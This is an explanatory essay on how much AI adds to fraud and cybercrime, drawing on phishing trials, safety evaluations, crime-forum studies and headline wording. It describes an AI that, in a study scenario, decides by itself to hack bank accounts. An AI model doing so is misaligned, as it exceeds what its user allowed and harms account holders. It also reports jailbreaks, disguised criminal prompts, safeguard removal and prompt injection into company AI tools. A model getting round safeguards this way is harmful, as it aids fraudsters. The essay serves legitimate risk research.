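AI fared worse in comparison with skilled humans in the largest recent trial of tailored phishing. For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent emails to about 7,700 people at a university as part of its security training. Their software looked up each address on the web and wrote a message to suit the person. How much AI added depends on what the sender would otherwise have done, as the table shows.

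| Without AI, the sender would have sent | Clicks per 100 emails without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 10.0 | +10.0 |
| A generic email | 3.9 | 10.0 | +6.1 |
| An email that a person had tailored by hand | 24.2 | 10.0 | −14.2 |

Generic emails did about equally badly whether a person or a model had written them. The gain came from tailoring, which is hard to reconcile with the common claim that phishing became more effective because AI corrected the spelling. If the groups were otherwise alike, the probability of necessity is at least (10.0 − 3.9)/10.0, or 0.61, meaning that at least 61 per cent of the clicks on AI emails would not have happened if the same people had received generic ones.

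A skilled writer would get fewer clicks per email by switching to AI, but an AI email costs only about USD 0.03. Suppose a person needs 20 minutes to research and write a tailored email. In an eight-hour day they could send 24 and expect about six clicks. For USD 30 they could send 1,000 AI emails and expect about 100 clicks. So AI could add a lot of harm even when the fraudster writes better emails than it does, provided that they can find enough targets and get past the spam filters. Czybik and colleagues found public information on only 3,310 users.

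AI matched the experts in the 2024 trial and fell well short of them in the 2026 one, but this doesn't mean that AI got worse, because only comparisons within a trial are much use. Czybik and colleagues used only free models on their own computers and did little to refine the instructions, so they regard their result as a lower bound. The trials also had different recipients. Generic emails got 12 per cent of people to click in one trial and 3.9 per cent in the other, and Czybik and colleagues cite a study of AI-written phishing sent to 36,699 people at companies, in which click rates exceeded 30 per cent.

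A click does not always lead to a loss, because the person may close the page or the bank may stop the payment. Survey answers are even less direct evidence of harm. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), participants read AI-written messages containing different amounts of workplace detail and chose what they would do. The paper notes that choosing "open the link" in a hypothetical survey is not the same as being observed to click.

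Longer frauds depend more on trust than on one good email. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) studied romance-baiting, in which a scammer befriends someone over weeks and then steers them to a fake investment site. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged messages with two partners, one human and one AI, believing that both were human. They trusted the AI more, and complied with 46 per cent of its requests compared with 18 per cent of the human's. The difference is large, but the study was small, and the human operators were presumably less practised than workers in a scam compound, who have scripts, training and quotas.

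### The marginal-risk framework

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, tried to make researchers state what they are comparing AI with. They were writing about open models, which anyone can download and modify. By marginal risk they mean the extra risk from these models compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. Their framework has six steps:

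1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and criminal law.
4. Present evidence of what the models add to the existing risk, given those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

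They applied the steps to seven studies of misuse and found six incomplete. They concluded that these six did not by themselves show an increased risk from open models, but not that the studies were wrong.

Using the framework, Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk as low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use AI too. They rated it as considerable for fake sexual images of real people. People could already make such images with Photoshop, but downloading and using a suitably adapted model takes far less skill.

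Such ratings can go out of date quickly. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no malicious users who had successfully automated the search for flaws with open models, and they assumed that better models would not greatly shift the balance between attackers and defenders. Attackers have since handed much more of their work to AI. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledged that the framework does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot deal with risks that nobody has thought of.

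A more serious weakness is that the baseline changes with each release. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, warn that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases even if each looks acceptable. If each new model allowed 5 per cent more fraud than the one before, ten reviewers could each report a small marginal risk, but after the tenth release fraud would be 63 per cent higher than at the start.

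Comparing a model with its rivals creates a similar problem. If two companies release equally dangerous models in the same week, each can truthfully argue that its own model added nothing, because criminals could have used the other. To measure what AI has added, a regulator should compare against a world without either model, as the 2025 study that modelled cyberattacks did.

Tse and colleagues, who work for the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI, recommend testing open models most strictly when they surpass the best closed models and more lightly when they are well behind. They add that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with a baseline.

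### The UK institute's fraud evaluations

Mai and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, a British government research body, tested how much 14 text models help with romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft. For each crime they wrote sequences of 12 questions covering six stages, from planning to expanding the operation, and checked the questions with law enforcement and policy experts. They ran each of the resulting 20,088 evaluations five times.

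Another AI model graded the answers from 1 to 6 on two scales. On "actionability", a 1 meant a refusal, a 2 generic information and a 4 material ready to use in a fraud. On "information access", a 2 meant roughly what a basic web search would find. For actionability, 88.5 per cent of the answers scored 2 or lower, and about one in 18 gave the user something ready to use. For information access, 67.5 per cent scored 2 or lower, so about a third were better than a basic search.

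Actionability depended most on the type of model. The table gives average scores for questions whose criminal purpose the researchers had disguised.

| Model | Actionability | Information access |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, with safeguards removed | 3.26 | 2.85 |
| o4-mini | 2.08 | 2.66 |
| o4-mini-deep-research, which can search the web | 1.94 | 2.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.45 | 1.77 |

The small Llama model was far from the most capable of the 14, but it rarely refused. Larger and newer models did not consistently score higher. Disguising the purpose raised the average score by 0.86 for actionability and 1.20 for information access. The models almost always refused openly criminal questions about identity theft, with average scores of 1.17 and 1.25.

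The two models with their safeguards removed gave ready-to-use material in 22.5 per cent of their answers, compared with 5.6 per cent for all models together. They supplied about 6 per cent of all answers but about a quarter of the ready-to-use material. The institute's summary, *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, states that this material came almost entirely from open models with weakened or removed safeguards. That can be true only if ordinary open models with weak safeguards produced most of the rest.

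Mai and colleagues had no comparison group using a search engine. Experts instead judged what a search would have found, which the paper lists as a limitation. The summary nevertheless equates the risk from most answers with that of a basic internet search. No participants attempted a mock fraud either, so the scores rate the help offered but don't measure how much better a fraudster would do with it.

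An average over 14 models may also understate how much AI could help a determined criminal, who can choose the least restrictive model and ask again after a refusal. The study did not cover cloned voices or fake video, which feature in many reported frauds, and its models are now more than a year old. It is good evidence that 2025 safeguards made text models much less useful to fraudsters who made little effort to get round them, but weak evidence about AI's total contribution to fraud.

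### A network attack without human help

In December 2026 the institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), a test of whether three OpenAI models could compromise a simulated company network without human help. The network, called Zero Energy, is the hardest the institute has built, and unlike in its earlier tests, nobody had planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost USD 168.

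Twelve successes out of twelve suggest a true success rate of at least 78 per cent under the same conditions, but those conditions favoured the model. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, that no security team was watching, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The absence of defenders may matter a lot. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting flaws but scored almost the same on evasion, 52 per cent against 51. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

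People often say that AI is only a contributing factor in an attack, and in the epidemiologists' sense that is still true of the institute's test. The full set of conditions included a person who set the goal, the disabled safeguards, the extra access and the missing defenders. Even OpenAI's definition of "Critical" cyber capability, its highest rating, describes a model that can attack well-protected targets "given only a high level desired goal", which somebody has to supply.

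But every cause is only a contributing factor in this sense, so the phrase is misleading when it implies that AI's part must be small. Breaking into a network like this one used to require a skilled attacker, and in the test it did not. Far more people would like to break into a company than know how, so removing the need for skill could lead to many more attacks. If someone without those skills used such a model to break in, the attack would very probably not have happened without AI.

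For a state-backed team that can already get into such networks, the same model might only make attacks cheaper or let the same staff carry out more of them. The institute compared three models with one another, not people with and without a model, so its result does not measure how much AI helps either kind of attacker. It does show that nobody can still assume AI needs a skilled operator.

### From a trial to a whole country

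Trials usually measure the effect of AI on one message, conversation or attack. To estimate the effect on fraud across a country, an analyst also needs to know how many offenders adopt the tool, what they used before, how often safeguards stop them, how defenders respond, and what else limits the number of frauds.

Refusal rates are probably the easiest of these to misread. According to OpenAI, Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests in tests that try to get round its cyber safeguards, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, but attempts are not independent because OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. Offenders can also turn to a weaker model without safeguards.

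Other parts of the crime may not speed up. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds and mapped the staff of one operation with about 300 people. Of these staff, 87 per cent did the chatting, while the other 13 per cent handled management, laundering, technical systems and the final stage of taking the victim's money. If AI took over all the chatting and the gang could retrain the chatters for the remaining work, the gang could handle up to 1/0.13, or nearly eight, times as many victims. If it could not expand that work, it would save on staff but rob no more people.

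An invented country shows how these factors combine. It has 1,000 fraudsters who all send the same number of emails. The 900 unskilled ones send generic messages and commit 4 frauds each a year. The 100 skilled ones tailor their messages by hand and commit 24 each, which brings the total to 6,000 frauds a year. With AI, an unskilled fraudster commits 10 a year. The figures per fraudster are close to the click rates in Czybik and colleagues' trial, and using them this way assumes that losses rise and fall with clicks.

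| Assumption, added to those above it | Frauds a year |
|---|---|
| No AI | 6,000 |
| 360 of the unskilled fraudsters adopt AI, and none of the skilled ones do | 8,160 |
| Safeguards defeat 90 of the 360 | 7,620 |
| AI draws in 50 newcomers, who commit 10 frauds each | 8,120 |
| Banks and email providers respond by stopping 10 per cent of all frauds | 7,308 |
| Criminals have enough bank accounts to launder the money from only 6,600 frauds | 6,600 |

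In the table, AI increases the number of frauds by 10 per cent, from 6,000 to 6,600. A headline based on the trial alone might say that AI makes phishing 2.5 times as effective, which would suggest 15,000 frauds.

The trial could also understate AI's effect on fraud, because it holds the number of emails constant. Suppose the 270 successful adopters and 50 newcomers use the time they save to send three times as many emails, and commit 30 frauds each. Without the limit on laundering, the total after the banks' response would be 13,068, more than double the original 6,000. With the limit, it would still be 6,600.

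Laundering therefore matters more in this example than anything a phishing trial can measure. Police could look for such a limit by tracking what criminals pay to use other people's bank accounts. That price should rise if AI is producing more successful frauds than the launderers can handle.

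## What offenders themselves say and use

A trial can measure how well AI writes a phishing email, but not whether criminals use it for that or what they used before. Some offenders and would-be offenders discuss these things on public internet forums, where they trade tools, advice and complaints. The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre has collected more than 100 million of their posts from over 15 years. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) used this collection in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* to find out what cybercriminals have done with AI since the release of ChatGPT.

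They searched for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (telling a model in plain language what program you want), and kept the 97,895 threads that began between 1 November 2022 and 10 December 2025. A topic model (software that groups similar texts) sorted these into 122 topics, 11 of them about AI. Two researchers then analysed 3,203 threads closely, and one of them read more than 20,000 further discussions.

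Not all of the 97,895 threads are about AI crime, because the search also matched words like "model" and "prompt", and one match was enough to include a whole thread. None of the 11 AI topics had more than 100 new threads in any month.

The researchers chose 300 of the threads for close reading at random and another 300 from across the topics. An AI model picked the other 2,603 because they seemed to concern coding with AI. Hughes and colleagues write that these 2,603 threads alone would have been "wholly misleading", because they left out more common uses of AI that the researchers hadn't thought to ask the model about. The model also sorted threads into finer categories, and put 106 of them, or 0.1 per cent, in the category for people whom AI had helped to overcome a barrier. The researchers don't use that figure because the model got these categories wrong almost every time.

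### What AI replaced

Until the end of 2025, they mostly found substitution. People who could already code asked a chatbot instead of searching the web for an error message, pasting in someone else's code or looking at a cheat sheet. One user tried ten scripts for sorting email before ChatGPT wrote one that worked first time. Many of the success stories came from people's day jobs or hobbies rather than crime.

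Beginners benefited much less from chatbots than experienced users did. Forum members warned that someone who doesn't understand code can't tell which part has broken or what to ask the chatbot to fix. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new security flaw or substantially improve an attack.

AI is often said to lower the skill barrier to cybercrime, which adds crime only if that barrier was keeping people out. Beginners could already get ready-made scripts cheaply or for free and rent attacks as a service, so a tool that writes code does little for those who never needed to write any. Cybercrime businesses are more often limited by the dull work of finding customers, avoiding bans and getting the money out.

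The forums also discussed "dark AI", meaning chatbots sold to criminals as free of safeguards, of which WormGPT is the best known. The apparent developers of one complained about how much attention the press and security companies gave these products, and admitted that theirs was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". Interest in such products declined after early 2024, and many users turned to jailbreaks, ways of getting round the safeguards of ordinary chatbots. By late 2024 they were complaining that a jailbreak usually stopped working within a week.

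AI made the clearest difference in work that criminals had already automated, such as running fake social media accounts, filling spam websites with articles and keeping up romance scams. One seller of fake intimate content described answering customers in a cloned voice and occasionally using a live deepfake on video calls. But much of this work paid badly and still took a lot of human effort. One sceptic guessed that if 5,000 forum members tried to copy a successful AI-generated influencer, 4,995 would fail.

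AI probably added more harm in sexual harassment. In 2023 a forum user offered to turn photographs of any woman into nude images for US$1 each. Few customers could have made such images themselves. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking these prices, because a high price would be a sign that safeguards are making the images hard to produce.

Sundriyal and colleagues found a similar pattern in fraud communities on Dread. They counted only 8 mentions of AI among more than 1,000 events in the communities concerned with carrying out bank fraud and laundering the proceeds. AI came up mostly in the communities where people prepare for fraud by acquiring tools and techniques. They concluded that their findings only partly support the idea that AI lowers barriers.

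### Coding agents in 2026

Hughes and colleagues later extended their data to 10 July 2026, which brought the total to 175,290 threads. New threads averaged about 11,000 a month, compared with 2,600 before, although some of the increase may come from changes in what the Centre collected. From January, forum members took up Claude for coding on a large scale, as ordinary software firms were doing. They mostly used it for general programming in support of illegal businesses, and again only people who already had skills used it effectively. Newcomers complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. Others announced finished AI projects, then found that nobody would buy them.

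The evidence for 2026 is weaker than for the earlier years. An AI model had picked out 548 of the 575 threads the researchers read, and that method had proved misleading on its own. The researchers are probably right that coding agents spread quickly, since mentions of Claude also jumped in a simple keyword count. Their finding that beginners were still making no progress is less certain, because people who succeed have less reason to post than people who are stuck.

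### Two ways it could go

The study's title refers to two scenarios. In the milder one, "vibercrime", criminals adopt AI piecemeal. Skilled coders get somewhat faster, beginners flood the market with fragile tools they don't understand, and the cybercrime business changes little. In the drastic one, which the researchers call the "Stand-Alone Complex" after a Japanese animated series, AI agents do most of a gang's work, and one person can buy the whole operation as a package.

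Hughes and colleagues found elements of both, but mostly the milder one. In one respect their findings don't go even that far, because vibercrime includes a lower skill barrier and they saw little sign of one. Several developments would suggest a shift towards the drastic scenario:

- Forum members sell or rent AI agents that run an entire operation, and buyers confirm that they work.
- People with no record of skill report a steady income without help from experienced members.
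- One person handles as many victims as a gang used to handle with dozens of staff.
- Automated gangs fight over infected computers, servers and payment accounts, because there aren't enough to go round.

More talk about AI would not be enough evidence, since the forums were full of talk about dark AI that achieved very little. Hughes and colleagues also expect new criminal markets to appear after ordinary companies succeed in automating whole jobs with agents, so that success may be an early warning.

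### What silence on a forum means

Anyone can join these forums, so they reveal little about invitation-only groups, professional gangs or state hackers. Members mostly discussed deepfake fraud against companies, such as the Arup case, as news they had read. The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported would not have appeared there.

The method could also miss new uses of AI. When the researchers checked the topic model against six forum boards devoted to AI, it left 43.7 per cent of the threads unclassified. The model needed at least 10 similar threads to form a topic, so it would overlook an unusual technique that only three people had discussed. The close reading partly makes up for this, but it covered a small fraction of the threads.

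The researchers argue that if AI had really changed hacking, somebody on the forums would be selling tools, services or tutorials based on it. This is a good argument, because forum members have sold almost everything else that worked. But the researchers interpret silence differently when they discuss writing articles with AI. Discussion of that technique peaked early and then declined, which they take as a sign that it worked so well that people no longer needed to discuss it. Sundriyal and colleagues similarly suggest that AI has become routine in some communities. The two interpretations can be reconciled, because forum members shared many tips about article writing early on but never did so for AI-run ransomware. Still, a decline in discussion alone doesn't show whether people stopped using a tool or got used to it.

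The data also end in July 2026, before the December publication of the British test in which OpenAI's newest models broke into a simulated company network without help. Forum posts from the spring can't show what beginners will do with models like those.

### What security companies see

Evidence from companies that monitor attacks seems at first to contradict the forum study. Anthropic rated a growing share of the accounts it banned as medium risk or higher. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) also report in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* that more people with low or middling skills were asking Claude for help with live operations, not just preparation. Technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of a user's risk score (0.28), accounting for about 8 per cent of the variation.

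Both findings could be true, because they measure different things. Guru and colleagues say their scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed. A beginner who asks Claude to map a victim's network can score highly even if the attack then fails, and the same beginner might complain about the failure on a forum. Attempts by unskilled people may therefore have risen without much change in the number of successes.

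The companies and the forum researchers agree that criminals mostly use AI to do familiar things faster. Of the 832 banned accounts, 69 per cent used Claude to develop malware or other tools, and only 6.5 per cent used it to move from one computer to another inside a network. TechTarget reports that less than 2.5 per cent of the AI-assisted actions that Anthropic and the telecoms company Verizon examined involved uncommon techniques. Anthropic supplied these data, so Verizon's findings on AI do not independently confirm Anthropic's. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers incidents only up to October 2025, and CGTN (2026) reports that it warned its assessment of AI's role might already be obsolete.

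CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, reported an 89 per cent rise in AI-enabled attacks in 2025. Palmer (2026) says in *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike* that the figure counts attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries". If that means every attack by a group known to use AI, the figure has the same weakness as the ransomware paper that MIT withdrew. It would rise whenever CrowdStrike recognised another group as an AI user, even if no group attacked more often. CrowdStrike, too, said that attackers were using AI to improve existing methods, and found that one piece of Russian malware with a built-in language model was no more effective than ordinary malware.

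CrowdStrike's counts may also be hard to compare over time. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026) reports that a second CrowdStrike report, published in August, included automated attacks for the first time, while earlier editions counted only intrusions by a person at a keyboard. Part of any increase over last year's totals would therefore come from the change in counting.

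AI can increase the harm from familiar attacks. If it lets a gang carry out an old type of break-in three times as often, the number of victims could triple without any new technique. AI can also do more than the forums suggest. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) describes an autonomous system at the security company Palo Alto Networks that confirmed 14,090 flaws in open-source software in two months, nearly all of them previously unreported. Forum members may not be finding flaws this way yet, but AI can now do it.

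### Who writes the spam

Researchers can also look at what criminals send. In *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025) worked with the email security company Barracuda to study messages its filters caught between February 2022 and April 2025. They used software that estimates whether a person or a language model wrote a text. These estimates can be wrong for any single email, but almost no spammer used a language model before ChatGPT came out, so the researchers could run the software on earlier emails and count how many it wrongly labelled as AI.

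Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that by April 2025 AI was writing 51 per cent of spam and 14 per cent of business email compromise, a more targeted type of fraud. DIGIT reports that the share for spam rose sharply in March 2024, while the share for business email compromise was already just above 10 per cent in July 2023 and grew little after that.

The OECD's incident monitor counts the finding that AI wrote 51 per cent of spam as harm that AI has already caused. Its entry is titled *AI Now Generates Majority of Global Spam and Malicious Emails* (2025), although the figures come from one company's filters and AI wrote only a minority of the targeted frauds. Shein (2025) reports in *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* that Asaf Cidon, one of the researchers, did not consider the figure worrying as long as AI-written spam remained text.

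Other estimates vary widely. Expert Insights' *AI-Generated Phishing Surges As Attackers Shift Tactics, Hoxhunt Finds* (2026) puts the AI-generated share of phishing attacks at under 5 per cent for most of 2025, followed by a 14-fold jump late in the year. ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year* (2026) describes a report by software company Kaseya that cites a figure of 83 per cent. These companies see different emails and detect AI in different ways, so the figures can't be combined into a trend.

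If the share of emails written by AI keeps rising while the total number stays level, the obvious explanation is that the same spammers are sending the same amount with a new writing tool. But AI could still have added victims if its emails work better, or if spam would otherwise have declined because filters improved. Suppose people in a country receive 10 million fraudulent emails in each of two years, and AI writes none of them in the first year and half in the second. In both years, there are 10 victims per million emails written by people. The second year will have more victims if the rate for AI-written emails is higher than that.

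| Emails that fraudsters would have sent in the second year without AI | Victims AI added if its emails work equally well | Victims AI added if its emails work 50% better |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0 out of 100 | 25 out of 125 |
| 8 million | 20 out of 100 | 45 out of 125 |

The number of emails is the same in all four cases, and AI's share of them is always 50 per cent, but the share of victims AI is responsible for ranges from zero to 36 per cent.

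Barracuda found that the AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer mistakes than the others but conveyed no more urgency, which suggests that attackers had polished their messages without changing their tactics. In the large university trial, generic phishing emails did about equally well whether a person or a model wrote them. But spammers seem to use AI to reword the same message many times, which may get more copies past the filters.

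The total volume is uncertain too. The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG, 2026) counted 1,069,681 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2026, 10 per cent more than in the previous quarter but still well below its count when ChatGPT came out. Expert Insights' *AI Powers Phishing Attacks Every 19 Seconds in 2025* reports a much steeper rise at the security company Cofense, from one malicious email every 42 seconds in 2024 to one every 19 seconds in 2025. That is an increase from about 2,100 a day to 4,500, which a few new customers could explain, as with SlashNext's figures. The evidence fits substitution in bulk spam fairly well, but it is too weak to rule out a modest number of added victims.

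### Harm from AI that no criminal used

AI could also increase crime without any criminal using it. Hughes and colleagues suggest that its most important effect on cybercrime may come through the job market, if layoffs and weak hiring push skilled developers into fraud. From the middle of 2025, forum members increasingly worried about losing work to AI, and in 2026 many reported that freelance jobs were becoming scarce.

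Suppose that AI coding tools lead firms to lay off 1,000 developers, and that 10 of them turn to fraud and each defraud 20 people with emails they write themselves. If those 10 would otherwise have kept their jobs and stayed honest, AI was a contributory cause of 200 frauds, along with the developers' own decisions and whatever made their victims vulnerable. Yet investigators would find no use of AI in any of the cases, so p in the attributable-fraction formula would be zero and the formula would attribute none of the frauds to AI.

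To count these 200 cases, an analyst would have to estimate how much fraud there would have been if neither criminals nor software firms had used AI. An analyst measuring AI's overall effect on crime needs to include them, though one deciding whether to restrict criminals' access to chatbots can reasonably leave them out.

The idea that losing jobs to AI pushes developers into cybercrime is so far mostly speculation. Complaints about work on crime forums come from people who are already there, so they can't show that layoffs brought those people in. Companies also cut jobs for other reasons, such as high interest rates, and may blame AI. Court records would be better evidence if they showed that more of the people convicted of cybercrime were developers who had recently lost their jobs, especially in the kinds of programming where AI had replaced the most people.

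There is stronger evidence that companies' own AI gives criminals new targets. In February 2026 CrowdStrike reported that attackers had inserted malicious instructions into AI tools at more than 90 organisations. In August CrowdStrike (2026) reported that hackers linked to North Korea had tampered with 131 software packages for building AI systems. CrowdStrike also described a case of "LLMjacking", the hijacking of a firm's access to an AI model, in which nearly 200,000 requests went through in two minutes. The forum study found almost no discussion of such attacks, apart from a few mentions of badly built websites that AI had coded. This is probably another sign that public forums reveal little about more capable attackers.

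If a company had not installed an AI tool, an attack on that tool could not have happened, even if the attackers used no AI. But the company might still have suffered a different attack. Hackers who tamper with AI packages could have chosen other popular software instead, as North Korean groups had done before, so some of these attacks replace older kinds of attack.

Indirect effects can also reduce crime. Some romance scammers on the forums complained that lonely people now talk to chatbots instead of to them, and that the public has become more suspicious of online strangers. Spammers who live off advertising said Google's AI summaries had cut traffic to their websites. Many responded by using AI to produce even more pages, which increased the amount of spam.

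## What causal words tell readers, and which words the evidence supports

Most people read headlines rather than phishing trials or studies of criminal forums, and they judge from the verb how much difference AI made. Writers choose that verb freely, and they used different ones to describe the same figure of 55 per cent in INTERPOL's finding about Africa.

The coverage included *AI Fuels 55% of African Cybercrimes as Losses Top $480 Million* (2026) from OCCRP, an international network of investigative journalists; *AI boosting cybercrime in Africa, warns Interpol* (2026) from Semafor; *AI Now Drives 55% of Cybercrime in Africa, INTERPOL Finds* (Diarra, 2026) from the Rio Times; and *INTERPOL* (Gachie, 2026) from the Kenyan news site Citizen Digital. The table compares their wording with INTERPOL's and that of three sources discussed earlier.

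| Source | Headline or title | Text or page description |
|---|---|---|
| INTERPOL, announcement | "linked to" | "enabling" |
| JURIST | "linked to" | "now drives" |
| Muncaster | "accounts for" | "driving a surge" |
| OCCRP | "fuels" | "powers", "core driver", "contributing to" |
| Semafor | "boosting" | "making cybercrime easier", "enabled" |
| Gachie | "AI-enabled" | "involve" |
| OECD | "drives" | "linked to" |
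| Diarra | "now drives" | "now drives" |

Taken literally, these verbs range from "involve", which means that AI was present, to "driving a surge", which means that AI explains a rise over time. "Accounts for" is stronger than it sounds, because it implies that removing AI would cut cybercrime by more than half. INTERPOL's survey apparently did not count cases, so it supports none of these claims.

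The strongest wording isn't always in the headline. INTERPOL and JURIST used "linked to" in the headline and a stronger verb in the first sentence, while the OECD and Gachie did the reverse. OCCRP had used all four of its terms by the end of its first sentence. It also gave the number of countries surveyed as 26, not 36.

The claim about losses also changed. INTERPOL said three things had primarily driven the rise, of which only AI-facilitated scams necessarily involve AI. Muncaster wrote, more cautiously, that the three had "helped to drive" the rise. The OECD's AI-written summary describes criminals' use of AI as "resulting in $484 million in losses", which attributes the whole total to AI, even though losses were already USD 192 million before the rise.

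### Readers hear causes in cautious words

Always writing "linked to" may not avoid the problem. Medical journals have tried something similar for years, and the results are not encouraging.

Haber, Wieten and colleagues (2022), in *Causal and Associational Language in Observational Health Research*, reviewed 1,170 studies, 65 from each of 18 leading medical and epidemiological journals. None had randomly assigned people to groups. For each study, two reviewers separately picked out the sentence linking the suspected cause to the outcome and rated how strongly it implied causation. A third reviewer then settled the final rating.

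"Associate" was by far the most common linking word, appearing in 45.7 per cent of abstracts. "Cause" was the main linking word in only nine abstracts. Yet the reviewers thought that about half of the linking sentences moderately or strongly implied causation.

The reviewers also rated the words on their own. Of 47 reviewers, 26 found at least some causal meaning in "associate", and "cause" was the only word on which they nearly all agreed. They ranked "link" slightly above "associate" in causal strength, with "contribute" and "increase" higher up. *Watch your language*, a review of 200 veterinary studies, counts "linked to" and "associated" as non-causal and "contributes to" as causal. Even if authors follow that classification, some readers may take "associated" to imply causation.

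Haber and colleagues' reviewers were volunteers with an interest in causal inference. Two of them working separately gave the same rating to only 35 per cent of abstracts. They did not rate "drives" or "fuels", and newspaper readers may understand causal words differently than the reviewers did. But if people trained to separate association from causation think "associated" implies a cause, the public is unlikely to find "linked to" neutral.

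The reviewers also compared the studies' wording with their advice. About a third of the abstracts recommended some action, and in 44.5 per cent of those the recommendation implied causation more strongly than the linking sentence did. Claims about AI can be checked in the same way. INTERPOL recommends more AI training for police, which makes sense if investigators often encounter deepfakes, whether or not deepfakes have increased fraud. A government that wanted to restrict voice-cloning software to reduce fraud would need to know how much fraud depends on that software.

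Vague wording can make weak evidence look better. *Hedges, mottes, and baileys* reports an experiment in which participants read abstracts of non-experimental studies, written in either plainly causal or ambiguous language. Participants rated a study's design and analysis more highly when the language was ambiguous, and thought its policy recommendations were at least as well supported.

### Asking the causal question openly

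The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán argued in 2018 that researchers who want to know about an effect should use the word "causal" and say exactly what they mean by it. If they call everything an association, readers can't tell what question the study was meant to answer, and critics find it harder to object that something else might explain the result. SlashNext's claim that phishing rose by 1,265 per cent "since" ChatGPT's launch is hard to challenge in the same way. Readers will take it to mean that ChatGPT caused the rise, but the company can reply that it only gave a date.

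Journals have begun to move towards Hernán's position. JAMA, a leading American medical journal, told authors to reserve words such as "effect" for randomised trials. Authors found ways around such rules. *Covariate selection strategies and estimands*, a review of 66 articles, found the term "risk factor" in 59 of them. Some authors discussed risk factors as targets for treatment, which makes sense only if the factors are causes.

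In 2024, Dahabreh and Bibbins-Domingo, in *Causal Inference About the Effects of Interventions From Observational Studies*, proposed replacing the ban with six questions. Bibbins-Domingo is JAMA's editor in chief. They wrote the questions for medicine, but the questions work equally well for the claim that voice cloning increased payment fraud:

1. *What is the causal question?* Did people in a given country lose more to payment fraud in 2026 than they would have lost without voice cloning?
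2. *What quantity would answer it?* The difference between the two totals, in money.
3. *What is the study design?* For instance, a comparison of languages that cloning tools supported early with languages they supported later.
4. *What does the design assume?* That fraud in both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way.
5. *How can the data answer the question?* Through banks' records of each loss, with some allowance for frauds that customers never report.
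6. *Is a causal reading reasonable?* Probably not if card theft, which voice cloning shouldn't affect, rose just as much.

Their argument also applies to experiments. They point out that random assignment does not make up for poor data or many dropouts. In September 2025 JAMA published more detailed guidance, called TARGET, for studies in which researchers describe their ideal trial and then imitate it with existing data. CAUSALab's *TARGET 2025 Guidelines Published in JAMA* lists several contributors from that Harvard research group, including Hernán and Dahabreh.

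A police press office doesn't need to follow medical reporting guidelines, but it could work out what the crime figures are being compared with before choosing a verb. An officer who doesn't know should not write that AI "drove" the figures.

### When AI is the subject of the sentence

A headline such as "AI drives cybercrime" also makes AI the subject and leaves out the criminals. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) tested how people divide causation between an AI system and the person using it. Participants in Britain and the United States read a story in which an AI hacked hundreds of bank accounts, then rated from 0 to 100 how far the AI and its user had each caused the losses.

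In the first study, with 50 participants, the user asked the AI only to "generate money quickly", and the AI decided by itself to hack the bank. The AI's average rating was 80.4 and the user's was 42.2. A second study, with about 160 people, varied who made the decisions.

| Who decided | Rating of the AI as a cause | Rating of the user as a cause |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose both the goal and the hacking | 62.2 | 82.0 |
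| The user chose the goal and the AI chose the hacking | 79.5 | 50.9 |
| The AI chose both | 78.1 | 48.0 |

When the user had ordered the hacking, participants thought the losses would have been about as unlikely without the user as without the AI, but they rated the user as much more of a cause. So in everyday speech, "cause" seems to depend partly on who chose to do harm, as well as on what would have happened otherwise. A statistician who writes that AI caused 100 frauds may mean only that there would have been 100 fewer without it, but some readers will take this as an accusation.

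The ratings also depended on whether the wrongdoer was human. A third study reversed the roles, with the AI asking a person to make money and the person choosing to hack the bank. The person was rated over 90, compared with 79.5 for an AI that made the same choice. The AI that gave the instruction was rated under 30.

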